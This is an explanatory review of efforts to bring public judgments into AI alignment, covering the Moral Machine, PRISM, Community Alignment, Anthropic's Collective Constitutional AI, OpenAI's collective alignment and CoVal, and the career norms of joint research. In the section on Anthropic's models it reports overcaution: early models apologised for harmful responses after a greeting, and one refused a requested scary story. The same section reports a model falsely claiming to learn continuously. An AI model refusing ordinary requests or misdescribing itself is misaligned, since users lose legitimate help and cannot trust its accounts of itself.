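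In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised version of the Moral Machine's question. They concluded that people had appeared to want cars to value some lives above others because the Moral Machine gave them only two options, much like the trolley problem in philosophy.

Users who think age should not count have no button for that view. If they click at random, they pull ΔP towards zero, so they cannot explain a figure as high as 0.49. But many people may believe that a car should ignore age and still save the child when they have to pick someone. Their clicks look the same as those of people who want carmakers to write age into the software. So the data are good evidence of how these users choose between a child and a pensioner, but much weaker evidence of what rule they would want. Similarly, adding a neutral option to a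 forced choice removed GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities.

The accidents were also unrealistically clear, since there was never any doubt about who the people were or who would die. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues added that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed real people whose names the public knows.

### PRISM

People can ask a chatbot about anything, and it seldom has to choose between two deaths. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose their own subjects. The team recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

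The British and American samples matched simplified census data on age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries, the team set up 33 separate national studies, with quotas to keep Europe and North America, where most of Prolific's workers live, from dominating. Participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

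Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They rated the importance of various qualities on a slider from 0 to 100. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with averages between 86 and 89. They agreed much less on whether an AI's values mattered, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides.

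They then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to them, and two had to be about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores.

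PRISM's main innovation is linking every rating to the survey of the person who gave it, so researchers can separate what people talk about from how they judge the answers. Some groups raised different subjects. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region. But subject doesn't explain all the disagreement, because people who sent nearly identical messages still differed over which answers they preferred. In one cluster of such messages, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

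### How the ranking of models depended on the sample

A ranking of models can change with the mix of people who rate them, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer model X to model Y. X wins with 54% in a sample with four younger people for every older one, but loses with 45% in a balanced sample.

Kirk and colleagues ranked all 21 models using a more elaborate version of such contests. They counted two opening answers as tied if their ratings were within five points of each other, and otherwise gave the win to the model with the higher rating. They then scored each model by how much time a random walker would spend on it if the walker kept moving between models and was more likely to move to those that had beaten its current one. A model therefore scores well if it beats other strong models. To limit the influence of subject matter,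 the team included only participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

The models are now obsolete, so only the changes in rank still matter. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

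Chance probably accounts for some of these changes. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the rankings varied a lot, and many of the top ten models could plausibly have ranked first. The groups from Africa and Asia were each only part of a sample of 1,500. Kirk and colleagues also reported the largest changes among 21 models, which chance is most likely to have exaggerated. Since participants chose their own topics, a model may have risen in one region because people there asked about things it handled well.

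Longer answers and answers that ended with a question got higher ratings, and refusals got lower ones, but these and other features of style explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings. OpenAI's models ranked considerably lower than in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between models. Its visitors ask more about programming and similar tasks, so the difference could be due to the people, the topics or both.

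Kirk and colleagues also tested how asking too few people could lead to a poor choice of model. They let a random group from the American or British sample pick the model with the highest average rating, then checked how well it suited others in the same country. Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population on average than representative groups, but worse for people who weren't white.

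Participants disagreed about which model answered best. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it appeared among the four opening answers, though this was well above the 25% expected if ratings were random.

This experiment gives only indirect evidence that a narrow panel of annotators produces a worse model, because it concerns the choice between finished models and the team did not train any on the ratings of different groups. Some of the disagreement may also be the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues later found in the same data. Kirk and colleagues had acknowledged that a slider is more demanding to use than a simple choice and that one person's 70 may be another's 50.

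### Why similar answers hide disagreement

PRISM's participants could express a preference only between the answers they saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, researchers can't tell from a person's choice which kind they would prefer.

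Developers usually get candidates by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Suppose a model gives a religious answer 4% of the time. The probability that four independent attempts include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 \approx 15\%$$

In the other 85% of cases, annotators who want a religious answer have to choose on some other basis, such as length. Recruiting more annotators, or a more representative sample, would not help, because a reward model learns from differences between answers and these answers do not differ in the relevant way.

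To find out whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The team first tested these and two other dimensions in an online discussion with about 200 people in each of five countries. The two from the World Values Survey divided people most, so the main survey focused on them.

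For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as how to overcome stage fright or what to buy a five-year-old niece, and chose between four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of a Llama model. The team also sent the requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the values in their answers.

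People's average choices were spread around the middle of both dimensions. In English, almost all of the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably make their values more varied.

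The 41% is less solid than it looks because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a person chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, compared with 35% for Indians. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular or self-expressive values, which gave people two options on that side and only one on the other. When they included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and opinion on tradition remained balanced.

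Leaving out the default also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions. If these were evenly divided, an American's score on each dimension is an average of about three choices. Such averages vary widely even among people with identical tastes, while each model's score covers every request. Some of the apparent contrast between varied people and uniform models must therefore come from having so few choices per person. This problem does not affect the finding that people fairly often chose traditional answers, which the models rarely wrote.

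### Asking one model for four different answers

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues have a model write all four candidates at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With ordinary sampling, a set of four included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. The new instruction, which mentioned neither value, raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

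They then tested whether models could learn from the more varied answers. They paired the opening messages from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: repeated attempts by one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and varied answers that one Llama model wrote as a set. GPT-4o played an annotator who always prefers one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one. The team adapted Llama models to these choices by four common methods, and GPT-4o judged whether the adapted models' answers fit the preference better than the original model's.

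With either of the first two sets, the methods that retrain the model did little better than chance. With the third, the retrained model won about 70 to 90% of the comparisons. One model that had to vary its answers produced more useful candidates than 21 models that didn't have to. The experiment isolates the effect of the candidates well because little else changes. But it shows only that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of tradition from GPT-4o's consistent choices. Real annotators are less consistent and care about several things at once.

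### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between AI answers. The team hired 3,603 annotators through a labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. The annotators came from the same five countries as the YouGov respondents but were different people. At each step of a conversation, they chose between four answers to a message that either they or the team had written. For the opening message, the team deliberately varied three of the answers and used Llama's default as the fourth.

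The paper compares the result with PRISM and with Anthropic's HH, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per message | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 messages |

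The last row matters most for studying disagreement. When ten or more people judge each set of answers, researchers can see whether opinion splits evenly or nearly everyone agrees, which they can't do with only one judge. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can help researchers tell a difference in values from a dislike of long answers.

The annotators are less representative than the survey respondents. A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region. The candidate answers also depend on one model to produce diverse values, so any value it doesn't produce will still be missing. Judging by the earlier tests, traditional answers will also be missing from about two in five sets.

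### Differences between countries and within them

The five countries in the YouGov survey looked much alike, and most of the variation was between people in the same country, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked about everyday requests, whereas the World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride.

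The Moral Machine's clusters, by contrast, broadly matched Inglehart and Welzel's map of the world's cultures. The two findings are compatible because Awad and colleagues compared the averages of 130 countries on matters of life and death, and averages can differ even when people within each country differ far more. Both results matter to a developer considering a separate version of a chatbot for each country. Separate versions might satisfy more people on a question about sex outside marriage, but they would leave most of the disagreement over help with a wedding toast unresolved.

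### Who designed the projects, and who has used the data

The Moral Machine has the clearest record of who did what. Two psychologists, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon, planned the research with the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. The three designed the experiment with Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of MIT, who built the website. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is not credited with the design but joined once the data existed to help interpret the results and write the paper. His colleague Jonathan Schulz joined for the analysis. The version of conjoint analysis they used came from political science.

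PRISM's credits are just as detailed but do not list contributors' disciplines. Hannah Rose Kirk, Scott Hale and Bertie Vidgen conceived the project and designed the data collection with two others. Kirk was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. The economist Maximilian Kasy advised on the experiment in which groups picked a model for everyone else, and a consultant from Prolific also gave advice. So some of the social science came from advisers, and some probably came from Kirk's own training.

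Community Alignment's author list gives authors' departments but not their tasks, so it does not show who decided what to ask 15,000 people. Most authors worked in Meta's AI research groups, but Karen Jusko belonged to its Social Issues Research team, and others worked on policy and governance. An outside advisory group reviewed the plans.

Researchers have since used the first two projects in ways their designers may not have planned. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kazuhiro Takemoto that applies the Moral Machine experiment to language models. Researchers have used PRISM to measure how consistent annotators are and to compare what people say they want with what they choose. For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the messages PRISM's participants wrote and replaced the participants' ratings with GPT-4o's. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has since used Community Alignment,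 or whether a company has trained a released model on either chatbot dataset.

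## What happened when public judgments were used to set a model's rules?

Participants in the Moral Machine, PRISM and Community Alignment judged outcomes and answers, but they had no say in the rules that developers give their models. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each began asking members of the public about those rules.

Anthropic already trained Claude on written rules, using a method called Constitutional AI. The constitution is a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." For each prompt, a grader model selects whichever of two possible responses better fits a principle. These selections replace annotators' choices in the reward model's training data, so changing the list changes the data without new annotators. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on alignment and law, points out that the public can understand and debate a list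 of principles more easily than the individual choices of crowdworkers.

Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles then in use, some of them inspired by the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In an October 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company conceded that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values. It had therefore worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) to gather rules from about 1,000 Americans, and had trained a model on the result. A 2024 paper of the same title by Huang, Liao and colleagues gives a full account of the process, including many of the choices they had to make.

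### From 1,002 people to 275 statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The team could not also match on race because it relied on the company's demographic tools. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people were confused and submitted spam or off-topic statements.

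The filter solved that problem but narrowed the population. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not skew the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But it excluded the other 42%, as well as anyone who had heard of ChatGPT but had not talked about it lately. A survey researcher would call this a coverage error, and it could matter here because people who know little about chatbots may want different things from them.

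Participants used Polis, an open-source website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Here they had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although the average calculated from their totals is 38. After CIP moderated the statements, 275 remained, so a typical participant voted on about a seventh of them.

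Polis chooses which statement a person sees next partly at random. It favours statements that are new, that many people already agree with, or that help sort participants into groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

### Group-aware consensus

The team scored statements by group-aware consensus because a simple vote count would let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. To find the groups, Polis first records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces this table to a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together, tries dividing the map into two to five clusters, and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

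The analysis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants. It grouped people only by how they voted on the statements, not by party or background. Most people voted on few statements, so most entries in the table of votes are averages, and some people could easily have ended up in the other group.

For each statement s, Polis estimates the probability that a member of group g agrees, and multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

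$$P_g(s) = \frac{A_g(s) + 1}{N_g(s) + 2} \qquad \text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P_g(s)$$

Here A is the number of people in the group who agreed and N is the number who voted, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and keep the first few votes from pushing it close to 0 or 1. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people and everyone votes on three statements.

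| | Agree in first group | Agree in second group | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95 | 30 | 125 | 0.29 |
| Statement 2 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.36 |
| Statement 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 0.80 |

Statement 1 scores 96/102 × 31/102, or about 0.29. Statement 2 scores 61/102 × 61/102, or about 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer people support it.

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. A statement could reach this score if about 85% of each group agreed with it, or if one group was unanimous and about 72% of the other agreed. The smaller group made up about 35% of participants, so a tenth of all participants, if they were all in that group, could have kept a statement out by disagreeing or by choosing "pass", which lowers the score just as much.

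*Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description fits a statement opposed only by a minority scattered across both groups, but not one that divides the groups. Suppose ten people in each group have a disability, and all of them reject statement 3 while everyone else supports it. The statement scores 0.80 and goes into the constitution. The method protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for Polis to put them in a group of their own.

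### Decisions the participants did not make

Participants wrote most of the statements and cast all the votes. The researchers made the other decisions, and they name alternatives for most of them.

| Step | What the researchers chose | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Population | US adults who knew something about generative AI | Recruit through social media adverts, their own networks or AI affinity groups |
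| Platform | Polis, where people vote on one statement at a time | Use All Our Ideas, where people choose between two statements |
| Examples | 21 opening statements that the team wrote | Offer a different set, or none, which had confused people in pilots |
| Moderation | CIP removed or merged about three quarters of the statements | Keep the duplicates as a sign of how popular an idea was |
| Cut-off | The highest-scoring statements, up to 95 distinct ideas | Keep every statement and give higher-scoring ones more weight in training |
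| Merging | Similar statements became one principle | Leave them separate |
| Wording | Each statement became an instruction to "choose the response that..." | Put the original words into a fixed template |
| Training prompts | The same prompts for the public's model and the standard one | Write prompts to suit the public's principles |

The 21 opening statements probably influenced the final constitution more than the researchers allow. Huang and colleagues think a material difference is unlikely, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were more likely to see the opening ones. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in recognisable form among the constitution's 75 principles, and the team had based five of those nine on Anthropic's existing constitution. Opening statements about marginalised communities and free speech did not make it in, and participants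 did vote for all nine that did, but people often agree with a reasonable statement that they would never have thought of writing.

The team also based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They wanted to compare the two constitutions fairly, and they worried that training might fail with a very different one. The cut-off was 0.723, close to the median score of 0.70. Each statement had at most about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so a few votes probably decided whether some statements were included.

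Scoring by consensus removed the most contested questions. The team dropped an opening statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about both. Few people would object to some of the remaining statements, such as those behind "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could bridge partisan divides. They also accept that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it, in which case some of the agreement comes from vague wording.

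Merging similar statements changed how much each idea counted. The team combined participants' ten statements about objectivity and bias into four principles. Anthropic explained that some people might have repeated an idea only because they had not seen someone else's version, and the team did not want to give such ideas extra weight by accident. It also admitted that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved the majority's opinions better, and that it wasn't sure it had made the right choice.

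Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles. Under one, the model should choose the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", and under another, the response that least promotes hate speech. When two principles conflict, the model has to balance them, and the team writes that such trade-offs will need much more human input.

### The public's model and the standard one

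The team estimated that the two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's constitution had principles with no close match in the public one, such as avoiding the impression of medical authority and preferring responses suitable for children.

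Anthropic then trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller version of Claude, one on each constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback that taught both models to be helpful. This made the comparison clean, but it also meant that the public's principles replaced only one part of the training. The first versions of both models were so cautious that the company called them annoying. When a tester typed "hey", one apologised for its earlier "inappropriate and harmful" responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Participants had no part in that decision either, though it had a large effect on the models' behaviour.

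The public's model and the standard model scored almost the same on standard tests of broad knowledge and language (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. For harmlessness, the standard model rated 22 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. The paper calls this difference barely statistically significant, while the blog post reports no significant difference.

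The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small. The comparison covered only two models, one per constitution, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training.

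On OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion polls, the public's model matched Americans' answers less closely than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give opinions, which follows from the public's wish for an impartial AI. If they are right, similarity to public opinion is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's rules.

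Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained that it was real, while the standard model responded that it had no view on controversial claims.

Other examples suggest that some principles changed meaning in training. The public's constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and when a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the standard model wrote one. The participants who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of menacing machines, not ghost stories. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model claimed to be learning continuously, whereas the standard model correctly said that its knowledge did not change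 after training. Training seems to have rewarded the claim of learning, when people had probably wanted an AI that actually improves.

These examples show that a constitution can change what a model says, but they don't show how reliably it does so. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific one.

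### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying others to design consultations. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's non-profit organisation for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 applicants applied, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). *Democratic inputs*, where the teams share their code, lists projects including one modelled on case law, one based on social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting) and one aimed at underserved populations.

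The teams had some of the same difficulties as Anthropic and CIP. OpenAI mentions that it was hard to recruit people on both sides of the digital divide, turn diverse views into one coherent document, and make the process transparent enough for the public to trust. According to the news site Rappler, the Collective Dialogues team found that people trusted a process more when it combined AI with other steps, such as having experts select clauses or holding a final vote. In the same project, 85% of participants supported a clause that called for regular updates to whatever policy they chose. As with the vaguer statements on Polis, people can easily agree with this clause without agreeing on the policy.

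OpenAI then planned a process of its own, from collecting outside views to training models on them.

### Comparing the public's rankings with the Model Spec

OpenAI wanted to compare public opinion with the rules in its Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft in May 2024. By February 2025, the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

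OpenAI published the main results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Researchers had used AI to write responses that reflected different views of the ideal answer. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

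OpenAI also gave the Spec to its model GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same responses by what the Spec implied. The participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

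The 80% figure measures people's agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the document leaves a lot open to interpretation, and the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, so the ranker could agree with people partly because it had already learned what they like. Running it again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depends on the document.

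OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response once many more people take part.

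OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals only clarified ambiguous wording where people wanted what the Spec already intended, while others would have changed its principles. OpenAI said that it was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, and that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert advice. It promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Spec, but it is unconfirmed whether all of them appeared there.

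Anthropic's participants chose principles without seeing how a model would apply them, which may be why "least scary" ruled out a ghost story. OpenAI's participants instead judged particular responses, from which researchers and AI models inferred the principles. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the inferred rules, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

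### The moral graph

Both companies found rules by looking for agreement, which works badly when people want different things for good reasons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose collecting the considerations behind people's choices and asking which are wiser.

Moral Graph Elicitation uses a "values card" to record what someone thinks matters in a situation. People then compare two cards for the same situation, and if they judge the second to be wiser, the procedure records a link from the first card to the second. These links form the moral graph. Each comparison includes the context, so a consideration can be the wiser choice in one situation but not in another.

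In an invented example, a student asks a chatbot whether to drop out of university. One participant thinks the chatbot should respect the student's independence, and another thinks it should help the student work out what has gone wrong. A vote between "don't interfere" and "advise the student to stay" might split evenly, and a consensus score would eliminate both. But many people on either side might agree that helping the student understand the problem is a wiser way of respecting their independence. The graph would record that judgment, and a developer could use it as guidance.

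Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman distinguish values in this sense from preferences, goals and norms. They worry that AI systems that only follow their operators' intentions will do so even when it harms the public, for example by waging wars or making addictive products. They argue that values from a moral graph could steer powerful models towards solutions that benefit everyone.

The method still depends on who takes part and what "wiser" means to them. A religious participant and a secular one could each see the other's card as less wise than their own. The judgments could also form a cycle, with a second card judged wiser than the first, a third wiser than the second, and the first wiser than the third. In either case, someone has to decide how to interpret the graph. No company is confirmed to have trained a released model on such a graph.

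### Sample size, framing and the company's final say

A sample of 1,000 can estimate a national percentage to within about three points, so the number of participants is not the main weakness of Anthropic's consultation. But the average statement received at most about 140 votes, which widens the margin to about eight points. Huang and colleagues accept that their sample was small and not global, and say they avoided strong claims about the will of the American public. For communities with little experience of AI, they recommend more teaching and more time for discussion, which would also reduce the need to screen people out.

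OpenAI recruited a similar number of people but spread them across 19 countries. A third were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to describe opinion in any one of them. OpenAI calls the study an early experiment and acknowledges that the pool was small and that the English requirement introduced selection bias.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Its participants judged each response on its own, so someone could approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety or about users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Anthropic described its process as deliberation, but its participants only voted on statements and added their own, without discussing them with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants talk to each other and showing them examples of how a model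 behaves. A study that did both would combine the strengths of the two companies' methods, but it would take much more of each participant's time.

The companies kept the final decision in both cases. The instructions to Anthropic's participants said that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab" and that the company would use the rules to instruct its chatbot directly. Anthropic trained a model on the participants' rules as an experiment, but when it published the results, Claude still relied on the constitution chosen by employees.

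Huang and colleagues defend the process partly with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people can accept principles they disagree with if the procedure for choosing them is fair. Every participant had an equal chance to express views and vote, but the researchers made the decisions about moderation, merging and training. Huang and colleagues say that their method does not give the public a say in how an AI company is run, and that it would do harm if it distracted people from that question.

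OpenAI argues that its own review can account for dangers that rankings of single responses cannot reveal. A participant may see nothing wrong with one persuasive political message, while the company has to consider what happens if someone requests a million of them, each written for a different voter. This is a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically, but it doesn't explain why only the company should weigh the danger against the public's wishes. OpenAI could have described the danger to participants and asked them again.

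### What was still in use in 2026

It is unconfirmed whether any of the principles from Anthropic's 2023 consultation still influenced Claude in 2026.

There is better evidence that OpenAI continued its work. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in ways for the public to give feedback, including collective alignment. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released a dataset based on the same 1,000 or so participants. After ranking the responses to a prompt, these people had rated six criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own.

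After cleaning, the full version of CoVal contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of them contradictory. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary, while others wanted it to include the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. The shorter version therefore has the same weakness as the 2023 constitution, but anyone can check the full version to see what the researchers left out.

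The team also tested whether the criteria predict people's choices. For 140 of the prompts, it took the response that participants had ranked highest and had a model produce two rewrites, one meant to meet more of the criteria and one meant only to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked the three versions. The version that met the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the team averaged the rankings from everyone who judged a prompt, the criteria predicted the order of about three pairs in four.

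The criteria are therefore a fair guide to what a group wants but a weak one to what any one person wants, as one would expect if people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues used them to compare models in the GPT-5 family, and offer them to other researchers for examining disagreement. They stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has trained a released model on the criteria.

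## How do careers and publication norms work against joint research?

OpenAI and Anthropic could announce the results of their public consultations in a blog post, but university researchers need publications that their departments will count towards a job or promotion. Departments in the two fields count different kinds of publication. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review complete papers and print them in proceedings, while most social scientists publish in journals. A joint team has to decide which field's system to write for, and that decision affects how it does the research.

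### Conferences and journals

Conferences set fixed dates for submissions and decisions. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took submissions for its 2025 meeting until 30 January, announced its decisions on 1 May and met in July. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had a deadline of 15 May, announced its decisions in September and met in December. Journals take submissions all year, but authors don't know when they will get a decision and often have to revise a paper more than once.

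Journal review can be about as fast as conference review. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a study of interdisciplinary careers, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) found that 711 articles in two journals spent a median of 85 days under review, slightly less than the 91 days between ICML's deadline and its decisions. But the whole process can take years. They presented early versions of their own paper in 2012 and finished a draft in July 2015, and the journal published it in 2017.

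| | Machine-learning conference | Social science journal |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A fixed date each year | None |
| Decision | After 91 days at ICML 2025 and 126 days at NeurIPS 2025 | After weeks or many months, often with requests for revision |
| Length | Eight pages at ICML 2025 and nine at NeurIPS 2025, plus references and appendices | Up to 12,000 words at the *American Political Science Review* |
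| Preprints | Common before or during review | Common in some disciplines and rare in others |
| Author order | Usually the main contributor first and the senior researcher last | Often by contribution, but traditionally alphabetical in economics |
| Preregistration | Rare | Common for experiments in psychology and political science |
| Ethics review | Authors answer a checklist when they submit | Authors usually need a board's approval before they collect data |

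Most survey methodologists already list authors by contribution, so they can agree with engineers on an author order more easily than economists could. But a methodologist whose name comes sixth of twelve may struggle to convince a hiring committee that she designed the questions. A statement of who did what, like the one in PRISM, helps her show this.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, is hard to reconcile with machine learning, where engineers usually train a model many times with different settings and keep what works. A joint team can preregister the survey and describe the training as exploratory, as long as both sides agree to this before the data arrive. Ethics review can also cause friction because developers often treat annotators as workers, whereas social scientists who run experiments on the same people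 have to treat them as research participants.

In 2024, researchers uploaded more than 1,500 papers with alignment-related keywords to the main preprint server, according to *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025). At that pace, a team that waits for a journal's decision before sharing its results may find that others have published something similar.

Conference reviewers also see few studies of people. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the papers on AI safety, 94% relied on automated metrics. The same conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so they now need many more reviewers. Eckman and colleagues note that few AI researchers are trained in data collection. A reviewer without that training may not see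 why a team spent two months testing its questions.

### One study on two calendars

Suppose a survey methodologist and a doctoral student in machine learning start a joint project in early September 2024. They want to know whether people rate a chatbot's political answers differently after being asked about harm, and whether a reward model trained on the ratings learns the difference. They allow six weeks for ethics approval, eight for testing the questions, four for collecting ratings, eight for training and analysis, and four for writing. These durations are invented, but none is generous. The paper would be ready at the end of March 2025.

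| | Rush to ICML | Wait for NeurIPS | Send to a journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question testing | None | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |
| Submission | 30 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | April 2025 |
| First decision | 1 May 2025 | 18 September 2025 | Unknown |
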